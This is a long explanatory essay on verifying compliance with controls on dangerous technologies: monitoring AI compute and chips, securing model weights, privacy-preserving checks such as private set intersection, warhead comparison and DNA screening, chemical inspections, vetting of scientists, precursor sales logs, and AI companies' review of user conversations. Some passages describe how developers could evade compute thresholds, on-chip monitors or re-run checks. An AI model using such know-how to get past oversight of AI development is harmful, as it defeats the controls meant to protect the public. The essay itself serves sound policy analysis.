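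A simpler idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. During ordinary training, these groups repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a 500-word answer to a user takes only a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow very little data in or out of the group. The group could still answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, though inspectors would have to watch the cables. Training methods that exchange corrections less often would make the restriction less effective.

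Baker and colleagues consider more ambitious ways of monitoring chips. Security features inside a chip could record its activity. External devices could copy the data passing between chips or measure power use, so inspectors could compare the results with what the operator declared. The external devices have a political advantage because both governments could examine them, and neither would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Scher and Thiergart expect one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

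The data such devices collect could include the developer's code and the model itself, so companies would need strong assurance that inspectors could not steal them. Cryptographic checks might let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the underlying data. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every implementation problem they identified, but they say operators could probably get around both the on-chip features and the external devices until substantial further research is done.

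### When the model is finished

A training threshold relies on dangerous capabilities coming from one enormous run at one identifiable site. Developers can get around this in several ways, including by spreading a run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with around 5,000 chips. Seven such sites working together efficiently could do 10²⁶ operations in three months, and each would look fairly ordinary. Monitoring would then have to cover far more data centres, most of them run by people doing nothing wrong.

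Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further on particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. California's law counts the developer's further training towards the threshold, but not *inference*, the computing done each time somebody uses the model. Longer inference can make the same model considerably more capable. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed threshold gradually becomes less protective.

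The most serious gap is that trained models can be copied. A trained model is a file of parameters, often called its weights. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies it doesn't need to train it and can run it on a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. No registry of large clusters would reveal this. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once, would still take a lot of hardware, so monitoring large sites can limit the scale of misuse even when it can't prevent it.

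Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of models that have not leaked in a secure data centre and monitoring that site closely. Governments could also check that the model a company submits for safety tests is the one it later releases. Some Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area where only approved code works, which could help prove that the two are identical. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this check soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government.

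It is less clear how anyone could check what people do with the model without reading their requests. Unlike a record of chip-hours, a record of requests is about the people who made them, most of whom will be writing emails or debugging software. If inspectors read the requests, a system that began by monitoring chips would come close to comprehensive surveillance. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to AI development and deployment that uses thousands of chips for several months.

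### Asking the people who work there

A secret training project needs engineers, and one of them may report it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, and the others are the on-chip features and two kinds of external device. Whistleblowers are available now and could report almost any kind of violation, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Engineers might stay silent if their government threatens their families.

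In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a programme of this kind for chip smuggling. It would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of any fines that result from their information. It would also protect them from retaliation and require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House.

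The table combines these assessments. Its readiness column draws mainly on the ratings by Barnett and colleagues, which they describe as preliminary.

| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | High for tracking shipments | Customers and purchases |
| Location check | The rough area a chip is in | In limited use against smuggling, low against governments | A broad location and the chip's identity |
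| Site inspection | How many chips are really there | High, with the owner's consent | The site's layout and size |
| Satellite and power data | That a large site may exist | Usable now, but only as a supplement | Buildings and electricity use |
| Workload checks | Whether a training run broke a rule | Low for most hardware and software methods | Possibly code, data and the model |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | High, but with uncertain results | Colleagues' conduct and trade secrets |

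### The dispute over on-chip controls

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra argues that effective controls inside chips would let governments monitor or shut down any computing they considered inconvenient, including normal business. Manufacturers could also use them to decide what customers may do with products they have already bought. Vipra adds that foreign governments could not know whether the United States was secretly making unmonitored chips for itself, and that their distrust would push them to build their own chip industries.

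China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in its chips, which Nvidia denies exist, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. If Chinese companies switch to domestic chips over such concerns, American tracking will cover less of the world's computing power.

Designers of these systems accept part of the criticism. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and they propose limiting it to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Both sides could also inspect their external devices, which partly answers Vipra's point about trust. Burga argues that, without export controls, preventing malicious use of advanced AI might require intrusive surveillance. This prediction may be right, but it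 doesn't show that the controls would stay limited once they existed.

Vipra's objection is fairly weak against a location check that reveals only a broad area, but much stronger against a chip that needs permission to run. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would help only if they were independent of one another.

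Nvidia's software has already changed purpose. The company built it to let customers track their chips' performance, and as of December 2025 it planned to make the location feature optional. A year later, some overseas customers must use the software for government audits. This is function creep in the broad sense, although Nvidia announced the change and had a reasonable purpose for it. Using the software to enforce limits on AI training would be another change of purpose and would need its own justification.

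Controls could also extend beyond data centres. Barnett and colleagues include restrictions on personal computers and gaming chips among the measures that halting dangerous AI development might require. They hope consumer machines could be exempt, unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little compute. They also list tracking the location and affiliation of important researchers, much as the consultants of 1946 wanted inspectors to do with nuclear scientists. They rate secure location tracking for chips as low in readiness, but tracking researchers as high because it faces no technological obstacle.

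## Can inspectors find a violation without seeing everything else?

A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb also sees the owner's medicines, letters and underwear. Garfinkel compared this with using a bomb-sniffing dog. The officer opens the bag only if the dog barks, and otherwise learns only that there is no bomb. The owner can hear whether the dog barked, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

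The example assumes a dog that is never wrong. If a dog barked at one harmless bag in a hundred, officers at an airport that handles 50,000 bags a day would open about 500 harmless bags each day. A more accurate dog would therefore protect privacy as well as security.

Garfinkel argued more broadly that analysing data doesn't require collecting it. Cryptographers have found ways for several parties to compute an answer from their records without showing them to each other. He thought people argued too much about how much privacy to give up for security, and too little about how to reduce that amount. He also suggested that arms inspectors could use such methods, since governments often refuse inspections for fear of revealing secrets. The methods are mathematically sound, but few inspectors have tried them.

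### Finding one phone in three lists

While pursuing a group of bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI obtained records of the phones near three banks at the times of the robberies. The lists covered about 150,000 users, and the only phone on all three belonged to one of the robbers. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, point out that outsiders don't know whether the FBI kept the other users' numbers, investigated them or shared them with other agencies.

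*Private set intersection* finds the entries that several lists have in common without revealing the rest. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes a version designed for this kind of search, using encryption that people can apply in any order and get the same result.

Suppose three agencies choose the secret numbers 3, 5 and 7. The first agency raises a phone number to the power of its secret number, divides by 23 and passes on the remainder. The second and third agencies then do the same to the number they receive. Phone number 5 becomes 10 after the first agency (5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10), 19 after the second and 15 after the third.

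| List | Phones | After all three agencies have encrypted them |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 2, 3, 5 | 18, 16, 15 |
| Bank B | 5, 6, 7 | 15, 12, 19 |
| Bank C | 4, 5, 8 | 2, 15, 13 |

Only 15 appears in every list. The agencies decrypt that entry and recover phone 5, but they never decrypt the others. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could break this toy version by trying every possibility. It also stores the lists under a different encryption that makes the same phone look different each time, so nobody can search for matches unless all the agencies take part.

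If far more phones match than expected, any agency can stop the search by deleting its key, and nobody learns the phone numbers until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant. This protection depends on the agencies being independent of one another.

The 2014 software took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 encrypted records, and the 2016 version took 10.5. That is easily fast enough for a robbery investigation, but both versions were research prototypes. Garfinkel believed that Estonia's government had used a related method to find tax fraud, though he was not certain. Web browsers already use similar techniques to warn people about leaked passwords without revealing the passwords.

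Encrypting the lists doesn't make a match stronger evidence. The FBI's search worked because few people had reason to be near all three banks at the right times. If each list held 50,000 phones drawn at random from a city of a million, about 125 phones would appear on all three by coincidence, and the agencies would identify their owners, nearly all of them innocent.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

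Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have limited missiles and bombers more than warheads, partly because inspectors could not confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it worked. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an arms control agreement.

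A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a physical version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). The country that owns the warheads, called the host, must show that an object is identical to a warhead the inspectors accept as genuine, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and makes bubbles in tubes of gel behind it. The inspectors must not see the pattern of bubbles, because it would reveal the warhead's design.

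The host therefore prepares the tubes in private. Suppose an unobstructed beam makes 1,200 bubbles in each tube, and a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 in one tube and 400 in another. The host puts 500 bubbles in the first tube and 800 in the second before the test. If the object is genuine, both tubes end up with about 1,200 bubbles, apart from random noise, and the inspectors could have predicted that result without visiting. A fake with a different structure would leave uneven counts.

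The host could still cheat by preparing tubes to match a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare a set of tubes for every object, including the trusted warhead, and the inspectors assign the sets at random. Suppose there are ten objects and a mismatched set has a 10 per cent chance of passing. The host's best strategy is to submit nine fakes with nine matching sets, which would succeed at most 19 per cent of the time. Three independent rounds would reduce that to less than 1 per cent. Cheating would also risk exposing the host's secrets, because uneven counts reveal something about the objects.

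Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. The genuine arrangement passed, and three of the four fakes failed decisively. The result was less clear for the fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would produce counts at least that uneven about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would want to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

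Another approach hides the object behind a filter that also absorbs neutrons. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, a 2019 experiment, inspectors could work out only the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter. That gives them an upper limit for the object, but a thick enough filter makes that limit useless.

Electronic detectors can also hide circuits that steal secrets or fake results. Kowitt and colleagues built a counter without digital electronics. It uses about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 carry the raw signal. The counter records neutrons during two brief windows after each pulse. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would otherwise arrive in one window, but not in the other.

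The ratio between the two counts was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, a difference that chance would produce about once in a billion tests. But the enriched sample was a foil 0.7 mm thick, and the team has not yet tested plutonium or fakes that differ in shape. The result also uses data from only two days, because the neutron source was unstable on the others.

The two sides would still have to trust the counter itself. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply several copies and let the host take apart all but two. If two of ten copies were rigged, there would be a one in 45 chance that the host left both intact.

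Software could also help count warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that lets a country prove it is complying with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. The prototype can't reveal a warhead that the country never recorded, which is the problem inspectors had with Iraq's secret uranium.

### Screening an order without reading it

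DNA suppliers also have to protect any trade secrets in their customers' orders and the full list of dangerous sequences, which could help someone make a weapon or evade screening. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that protects both and that a foundation launched in late 2022. Its developers include Kevin Esvelt, whose team got fragments of the 1918 influenza virus past 36 suppliers.

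The supplier's software cuts each order into overlapping pieces, some as short as 30 DNA letters, and turns every piece into a code. The hazard list consists of codes made the same way, so a dangerous piece produces a match. If the codes were ordinary ones, someone could work out the list by encoding every likely piece and seeing which ones matched. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key, divided among several servers so that no server can use it alone. The supplier disguises each piece before sending it, and the servers help to encode it without learning what it is. The servers also limit how many pieces anyone can encode, which stops a spy from reconstructing the list through millions of guesses.

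The developers tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real customer orders. It would have refused 0.41 per cent of the genes, all closely related to listed hazards. The developers therefore reported no random false alarms, although some of the refused orders were presumably for legitimate research. The test did not measure how many dangerous orders the system would miss. NIST, testing DNA screening more generally, had found by July 2026 that the median supplier caught about 97 per cent of the dangerous sequences in a standard set.

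The privacy protection costs little. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year, and the developers estimated that $50,000 of hardware could handle the world's orders for five years. Neither figure includes the cost of staff to investigate the matches.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an independent review, found a weakness outside the core cryptography. The servers did not reliably verify who was contacting them, so an attacker who tricked a supplier into connecting to a corrupted server could impersonate that supplier and get around the limit on guesses. The developers replied that they also watch for suspicious behaviour and that most of the hazards are already public knowledge. They have since fixed the login procedure.

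### Covering the equipment

Inspectors can also protect secrets without cryptography. The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 members comply, mainly by inspecting weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants.

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

- **Schedule 1** contains weapons such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine and research on protection.
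- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with limited industrial uses, such as an ink ingredient from which a chemist can make mustard gas. For most of the ingredients on this list, a plant must declare more than one tonne a year and faces routine inspection above ten.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. The thresholds are 30 tonnes for a declaration and 200 for routine inspection.

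These thresholds spare small laboratories and suit a treaty about armies. They are much too high to catch a terrorist group, since the attackers on the Tokyo subway in 1995 used only a few kilograms of sarin.

Under *managed access*, a host may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers before inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also let them choose a few rooms at random instead of opening every one. In return, the host must make a reasonable effort to answer their concerns another way. When inspectors analyse a sample, their instrument can run in a "blinded" mode that, much like Garfinkel's dog, reports only what is relevant, in this case chemicals the treaty covers.

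Inspectors have a good record of verifying what governments declare. The OPCW carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, some 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, left part of its programme out of its declaration. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine.

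The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals don't include chlorine, because it is needed to treat water. They also didn't include the Novichok nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 until members added that family of chemicals in 2020. Using an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still illegal, but inspectors don't look for unlisted chemicals during routine inspections. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

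### Confidential checks on AI

AI developers would want similar protection for their code and models. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The data centre could then report to inspectors only whether the results matched.

Inspectors could check a job by repeating only part of it. Suppose they divide the job into short stretches and the developer has falsified 5 per cent of them. Re-running 60 stretches chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was falsified. If the job had 1,000 stretches, they would be repeating 6 per cent of the work.

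The calculation assumes that a false stretch always fails the check, which nobody can yet guarantee. AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same computation, so inspectors must either control this variation or tolerate small differences. A dishonest developer could also design code and data to look innocent when inspectors run them again. Baker and colleagues list both as problems for further research.

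Safety tests could run in the protected areas on some chips, using code that both governments approve. This would hide the inspectors' test questions from the developer and the model from the inspectors. But Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing models is young, so a confidential test may still fail to measure what matters. Baker and colleagues raise a similar problem with training limits, since even proof that a developer stayed below a limit doesn't show that the limit prevents dangerous models.

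| Method | Status in late 2026 | What inspectors or suppliers learn | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private search of phone records | Research prototype | Phones that appear on every list | A suspect who left the phone at home |
| Zero-knowledge warhead comparison | Laboratory prototypes | Whether an object matches a trusted one | An undeclared warhead |
| Encrypted DNA screening | In use | Whether an order matches a hazard | An order placed with a supplier that doesn't screen |
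| Managed access | In use | What the host leaves uncovered, and whether relevant chemicals are present | An undeclared site or unlisted chemical |
| Confidential AI checks | Mostly proposals, with some components available | Whether declared work ran as described | Hidden chips or disguised code |

### Who decides what to search for?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen asked whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks and still leave people at least as free as they are now. He called such surveillance "provably beneficial". He used "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible. He left the exact definition of "beneficial" open, but it would have to cover personal liberties, many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science.

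Nielsen did not offer a design, but he was encouraged that designers have barely tried some obvious improvements. Existing surveillance systems rarely have much outside oversight or divide the work among people with different motives. The phone search supports his view, because it gives several agencies a veto and takes only a few minutes.

But all of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. The FBI knew which banks and times to search for. Someone preparing an unfamiliar weapon may not match any pattern investigators have thought of, so a system could protect everyone's privacy and still fail to detect a catastrophic threat.

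Whether the system is beneficial also depends on the question it is used to answer. If an agency replaced the three banks with three protests, the same software would identify the people who attended all of them, also in about ten minutes and without new hardware. The encryption would protect everyone else's privacy just as well as before. The agencies with keys could refuse, but the encryption would not require them to.

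Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to check photos that customers were uploading to its cloud service against a list of known images of child abuse. The plan used private set intersection, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. Critics worried less about errors than about governments demanding that Apple add other images to the list. Apple promised to refuse, and to use only images supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. It dropped the plan in December 2022.

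A secret list makes such changes harder to notice. Baum and colleagues say that, by design, nobody knows SecureDNA's complete list of hazards. Sherman and colleagues describe a curator who fills the list and a foundation that issues the software and the certificates everyone relies on. There are good reasons to hide a newly discovered threat, but if someone added a sequence for commercial or political reasons, a supplier might see only an unexplained refusal.

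American judges have debated a similar problem since the 1980s. After the Supreme Court approved drug-sniffing dogs, Justice William Brennan asked his colleagues to imagine a device that could instantly detect cocaine on a person. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that such searches are reasonable only if the authorities apply them evenhandedly, and that officers should arrest people only for conduct serious enough to justify prison. Both conditions concern how the authorities use the device rather than how much it reveals, so a perfectly accurate scanner that police used only in poor neighbourhoods would fail the first.

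Cryptography can help enforce such conditions once somebody has set them. Garfinkel cites work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll on how an agency can prove it is still using an approved procedure without publishing the procedure's details. A court could use such a proof to check that nobody had secretly added protests to a list of bank robberies. But if a legislature voted to add them, the agency could prove just as convincingly that it was following the new rule, so the legal controls on the list matter at least as much as the cryptography.

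## When do controls on materials become records of people?

A rule that only certain people may handle plutonium requires a list of those people. Encryption can hide parts of the list from an inspector, but somebody still has to decide who belongs on it and how much to find out about them. The number of names depends mostly on how widely the material is used. Few people need plutonium, but many buy a common cold medicine that contains an ingredient used to make methamphetamine, so controlling its sale can create records of far more people.

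### The loyalties of nuclear scientists

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear work under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also created a class of secrets called Restricted Data, which covers weapon design, the production of bomb material and the use of that material for power. According to the National Archives' *Classification 116*, a guide to the FBI's files, the bureau investigated the AEC's staff and applicants, as well as employees of contractors and licensees who had access to these secrets. Because the law controlled information as well as materials, these investigations included people who would never handle uranium.

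Investigators looked into a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", a phrase that still appears in *Security restrictions*, the current law on access to Restricted Data. A file on someone's associations also contains information about the associates, who may never have applied for access.

In 1949, members of Congress learned that the AEC had given a fellowship to Hans Freistadt, a communist graduate student doing unclassified research. Congress then voted openly to extend FBI investigations to every AEC fellow, including those whose work was not secret. This expansion, which happened within three years, was function creep in the broad sense.

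The most famous person to lose access was Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the 1946 plan for international control. During the war, Army security officers had known about his communist friends and relatives, and the AEC cleared him in 1947. In December 1953 it suspended his clearance, citing the same associations and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. At his hearing, the panel and the AEC's lawyer could read his FBI file, but his own lawyers could not. The FBI also listened to his phone calls, including calls with his lawyers.

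The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one. Information the government had collected to protect secrets from spies had helped his opponents win an argument about weapons policy. In December 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

Nobody knows how many spies the clearances kept out. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, had passed British vetting before he reached Los Alamos. His case shows that vetting can fail, but he was vetted before the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) existed.

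### Background checks and two prosecutions

The rules for pathogens adopted after the 2001 anthrax letters are more specific. According to the FBI's *Supporting Statement A* (2024), the agriculture and health departments send the FBI the names of people who need access to listed organisms, and a division that manages criminal records does the checks. Most of the grounds for refusal are matters of record, such as a serious criminal conviction, a dishonourable discharge, or citizenship of a country the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. The FBI can also reject someone it reasonably suspects of links to terrorism.

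The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it denied 18 people access in 2024, but that number doesn't show whether any of them was dangerous. There is little public evidence that the FBI has used the files for other purposes. In two prosecutions, however, concern about bacteria led to charges about something else.

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague expert at Texas Tech University, told his safety officer that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The report set off a terrorism alert. Butler then signed a confession to having destroyed the vials earlier, but later said he had signed under duress. Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges, most of them added months after the first, according to The Scientist's *Thomas Butler convicted*. One of his lawyers said the added charges mainly concerned a dispute with the university over payments from drug companies for research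 unrelated to plague.

The jury acquitted Butler of the central charge of lying and most of the charges about plague. It convicted him on 44 financial charges and three export violations, Malakoff reported in *Science*. He received two years in prison and a $15,000 fine, and had to repay the university $38,675 (Tanne, 2004, *Infectious diseases expert sentenced to prison and fined*). An appeals court upheld the result. Butler had served 19 months by the time the Supreme Court declined to hear his case (Miller, *Supreme Court won't hear Butler case*).

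The financial convictions may have been sound, but prosecutors would probably never have examined his contracts if he had not reported the vials. Another researcher who loses some bacteria might therefore decide not to report it, which would defeat one of the main purposes of the pathogen rules.

Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, used bacteria in his work. When his wife died of heart failure at their home in 2004, the bacteria led the government to investigate whether he was a terrorist (Beebe and Herbeck, *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges*, 2008). The bacteria turned out to be harmless. Prosecutors instead charged him with two counts of mail fraud and two of wire fraud over how he had obtained $256 worth of bacteria from Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh (CAA News, *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed*, 2008).

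Each count carried up to 20 years in prison. Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008) attributes the increase from a five-year maximum to the Patriot Act, but Congress made it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law on corporate fraud. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but Kurtz refused any deal. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the indictment because the allegations, even if true, did not amount to a crime, and the government did not appeal, according to eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008).

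### Chemicals that can make explosives

Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair, and strong solutions of it can be used to make bombs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying it at concentrations above 12 per cent without a government licence. Similar limits apply to nitric acid and several other chemicals. The rules require no record of who buys a weak solution, but a business buying a strong one must prove its identity and state its intended use. The seller keeps that information for 18 months, during which inspectors and the police can ask to see it.

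The rest of the system depends on sellers noticing odd behaviour, such as a customer who can't explain a purchase, or who wants an unusual quantity and refuses to show identification. According to the European Parliament, shops and online marketplaces can refuse such a sale and must report it within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious. This duty also covers some chemicals that anyone may buy at any strength, such as the acetone in nail polish remover.

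The EU rules therefore record far fewer people than a log of all purchases would. Their weak point for privacy is the word "suspicious", because a shop assistant could report someone over an accent or a beard.

It is hard to tell how many attacks these rules have prevented. The European Commission is preparing a revision to fix shortcomings found by its own evaluation, and consulted the public between March and June 2025 (Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*). Someone also has to follow up the reports. Before Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, customs officials had given the security service his name and those of several dozen others who had bought from a Polish chemicals dealer, but the service did not investigate him in time.

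### Signing for cold medicine

Since 2006, American shops have had to keep pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, behind the counter, check each buyer's identification and record the sale. Federal law allows a customer to buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. An adult who takes the maximum dose every day uses 7.2 grams in 30 days, so the limit rarely affects someone buying for one patient, but a parent buying for a family can exceed it.

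Paper logs could not stop someone from exceeding the limit by buying at several shops, so most states adopted the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), a shared database that checks a customer's recent purchases and sends the shop an instruction to refuse any sale over the limit. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, now runs it and says it covers 90 per cent of the country's transactions in these medicines, at more than 42,000 shops. An older Equifax page lists over 120,000 transactions a day, or about 44 million a year. Many people buy more than once, but the number of buyers must still be in the millions.

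Police can read these records too. NADDI (2016), an association of investigators who work on the diversion of medicines, describes "watch lists" that email officers when a suspect tries to buy pseudoephedrine. NADDI says 9,500 officers used the system in 2017. Federal law limits the logs' use to enforcing the drug laws and recalling products, and a watch list of methamphetamine suspects fits within those limits. But watch lists let police follow a named person through a system meant for counting boxes.

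It can also get innocent people into trouble. In 2009, Indiana police arrested Sally Harpold, a grandmother who had exceeded the state's limit by buying two boxes of medicine for relatives within a week.

After the sales restrictions, police at first found fewer methamphetamine laboratories and dumpsites, with 6,951 incidents in 2007, but the number rose to 15,314 in 2010 (FDA Law Blog's *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine*). Producers had learned to make the drug in small batches and to recruit groups of people who each bought a legal amount. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) found that electronic tracking helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratories. The Tennessee Comptroller (2013) compared four states that had tracked sales for several years with other states where production was high, and found no difference in the trends.

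NADDI cites a later 67 per cent fall in laboratory seizures, from 9,134 in 2012 to 2,989 in 2016. But by then Mexican producers were supplying most of the American market with methamphetamine made without pseudoephedrine, and few people needed a home laboratory. NADDI also counts blocked sales as medicine kept from potential criminals. In Oklahoma the system blocked about 4.6 per cent of boxes, according to KGOU (2016). Some of the customers turned away presumably just had colds, and a determined producer could send someone else to the counter.

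The economists Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg similarly estimated in 2014 that state restrictions on sales reduced the number of laboratories by 36 per cent, but found no change in how much methamphetamine people consumed. Reducing the number of laboratories is still a benefit, because laboratories cause house fires and poison children.

Action against wholesalers had a much larger effect on use, and it did not require records of people who bought cold medicine. In 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the ingredients American methamphetamine producers used. In an earlier study, Dobkin and Nicosia found that the drug's price then tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions halved. The price recovered within four months, and most of the other effects faded within 18 months.

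### Who may rent chips or use a restricted model?

Some proposals would make cloud companies check who rents their AI chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider would have to ask all of them, including someone renting a small server for a family website.

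Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a narrower version in 2023, with checks only on customers who rent enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. These customers are usually large companies that their providers already know well. An obvious way to evade the threshold is to split the work among many accounts, as methamphetamine producers split their purchases among many buyers. To catch this, providers would also have to identify smaller customers and compare their records.

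AI companies have also begun to restrict some capabilities to people who identify themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme, started in February 2026, that gives security professionals stronger hacking abilities than ordinary users get. Individuals must show government identification and pass a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September they have also had to log in with a physical security key. Anyone who objects can keep using the standard version of ChatGPT.

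Applicants to OpenAI's cyber access programme may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they want to do, and approval isn't automatic (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*). People in the highest tiers get a model trained specifically for security work. In 2025, OpenAI described a similar arrangement for vetted life science institutions. These programmes resemble pathogen laboratory licensing, because a fairly small group asks for something unusual and accepts conditions in return.

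The conditions can be intrusive, however. According to Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Grants Verified Defenders Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber*, some customers in the top tier must give up an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps none of their data, so that it can see how they use the model. OpenAI could then see their actual research, including security flaws that nobody has fixed yet, whereas an inspector at a pathogen laboratory sees its freezers and paperwork.

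An identity check can be done without keeping a permanent record. New York passed a law in October 2026 that makes chatbot companies verify users' ages before offering certain features, such as a chatbot that acts like a friend. The companies must delete the age information afterwards, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). The check still inconveniences every adult who wants those features, but deleting the information should leave much less for anyone to search or steal.

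### When the company reads the conversation

Most chatbot users have not applied for anything, yet their conversations can reveal more about them than a clearance file. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated tools analyse what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review flagged conversations and relevant patterns over time, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

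OpenAI adopted that more flexible test after it failed to report a dangerous user to the police. In June 2025 its software flagged conversations in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in British Columbia, described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company banned the account but decided that the case did not meet its standard for a referral, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and on 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has since said that it would report the same conversations today (BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*).

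OpenAI now reports far more people. It had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it made over 200 referrals, a pace of more than 800 a year and at least 26 times the earlier rate. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the figure, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people referred were dangerous.

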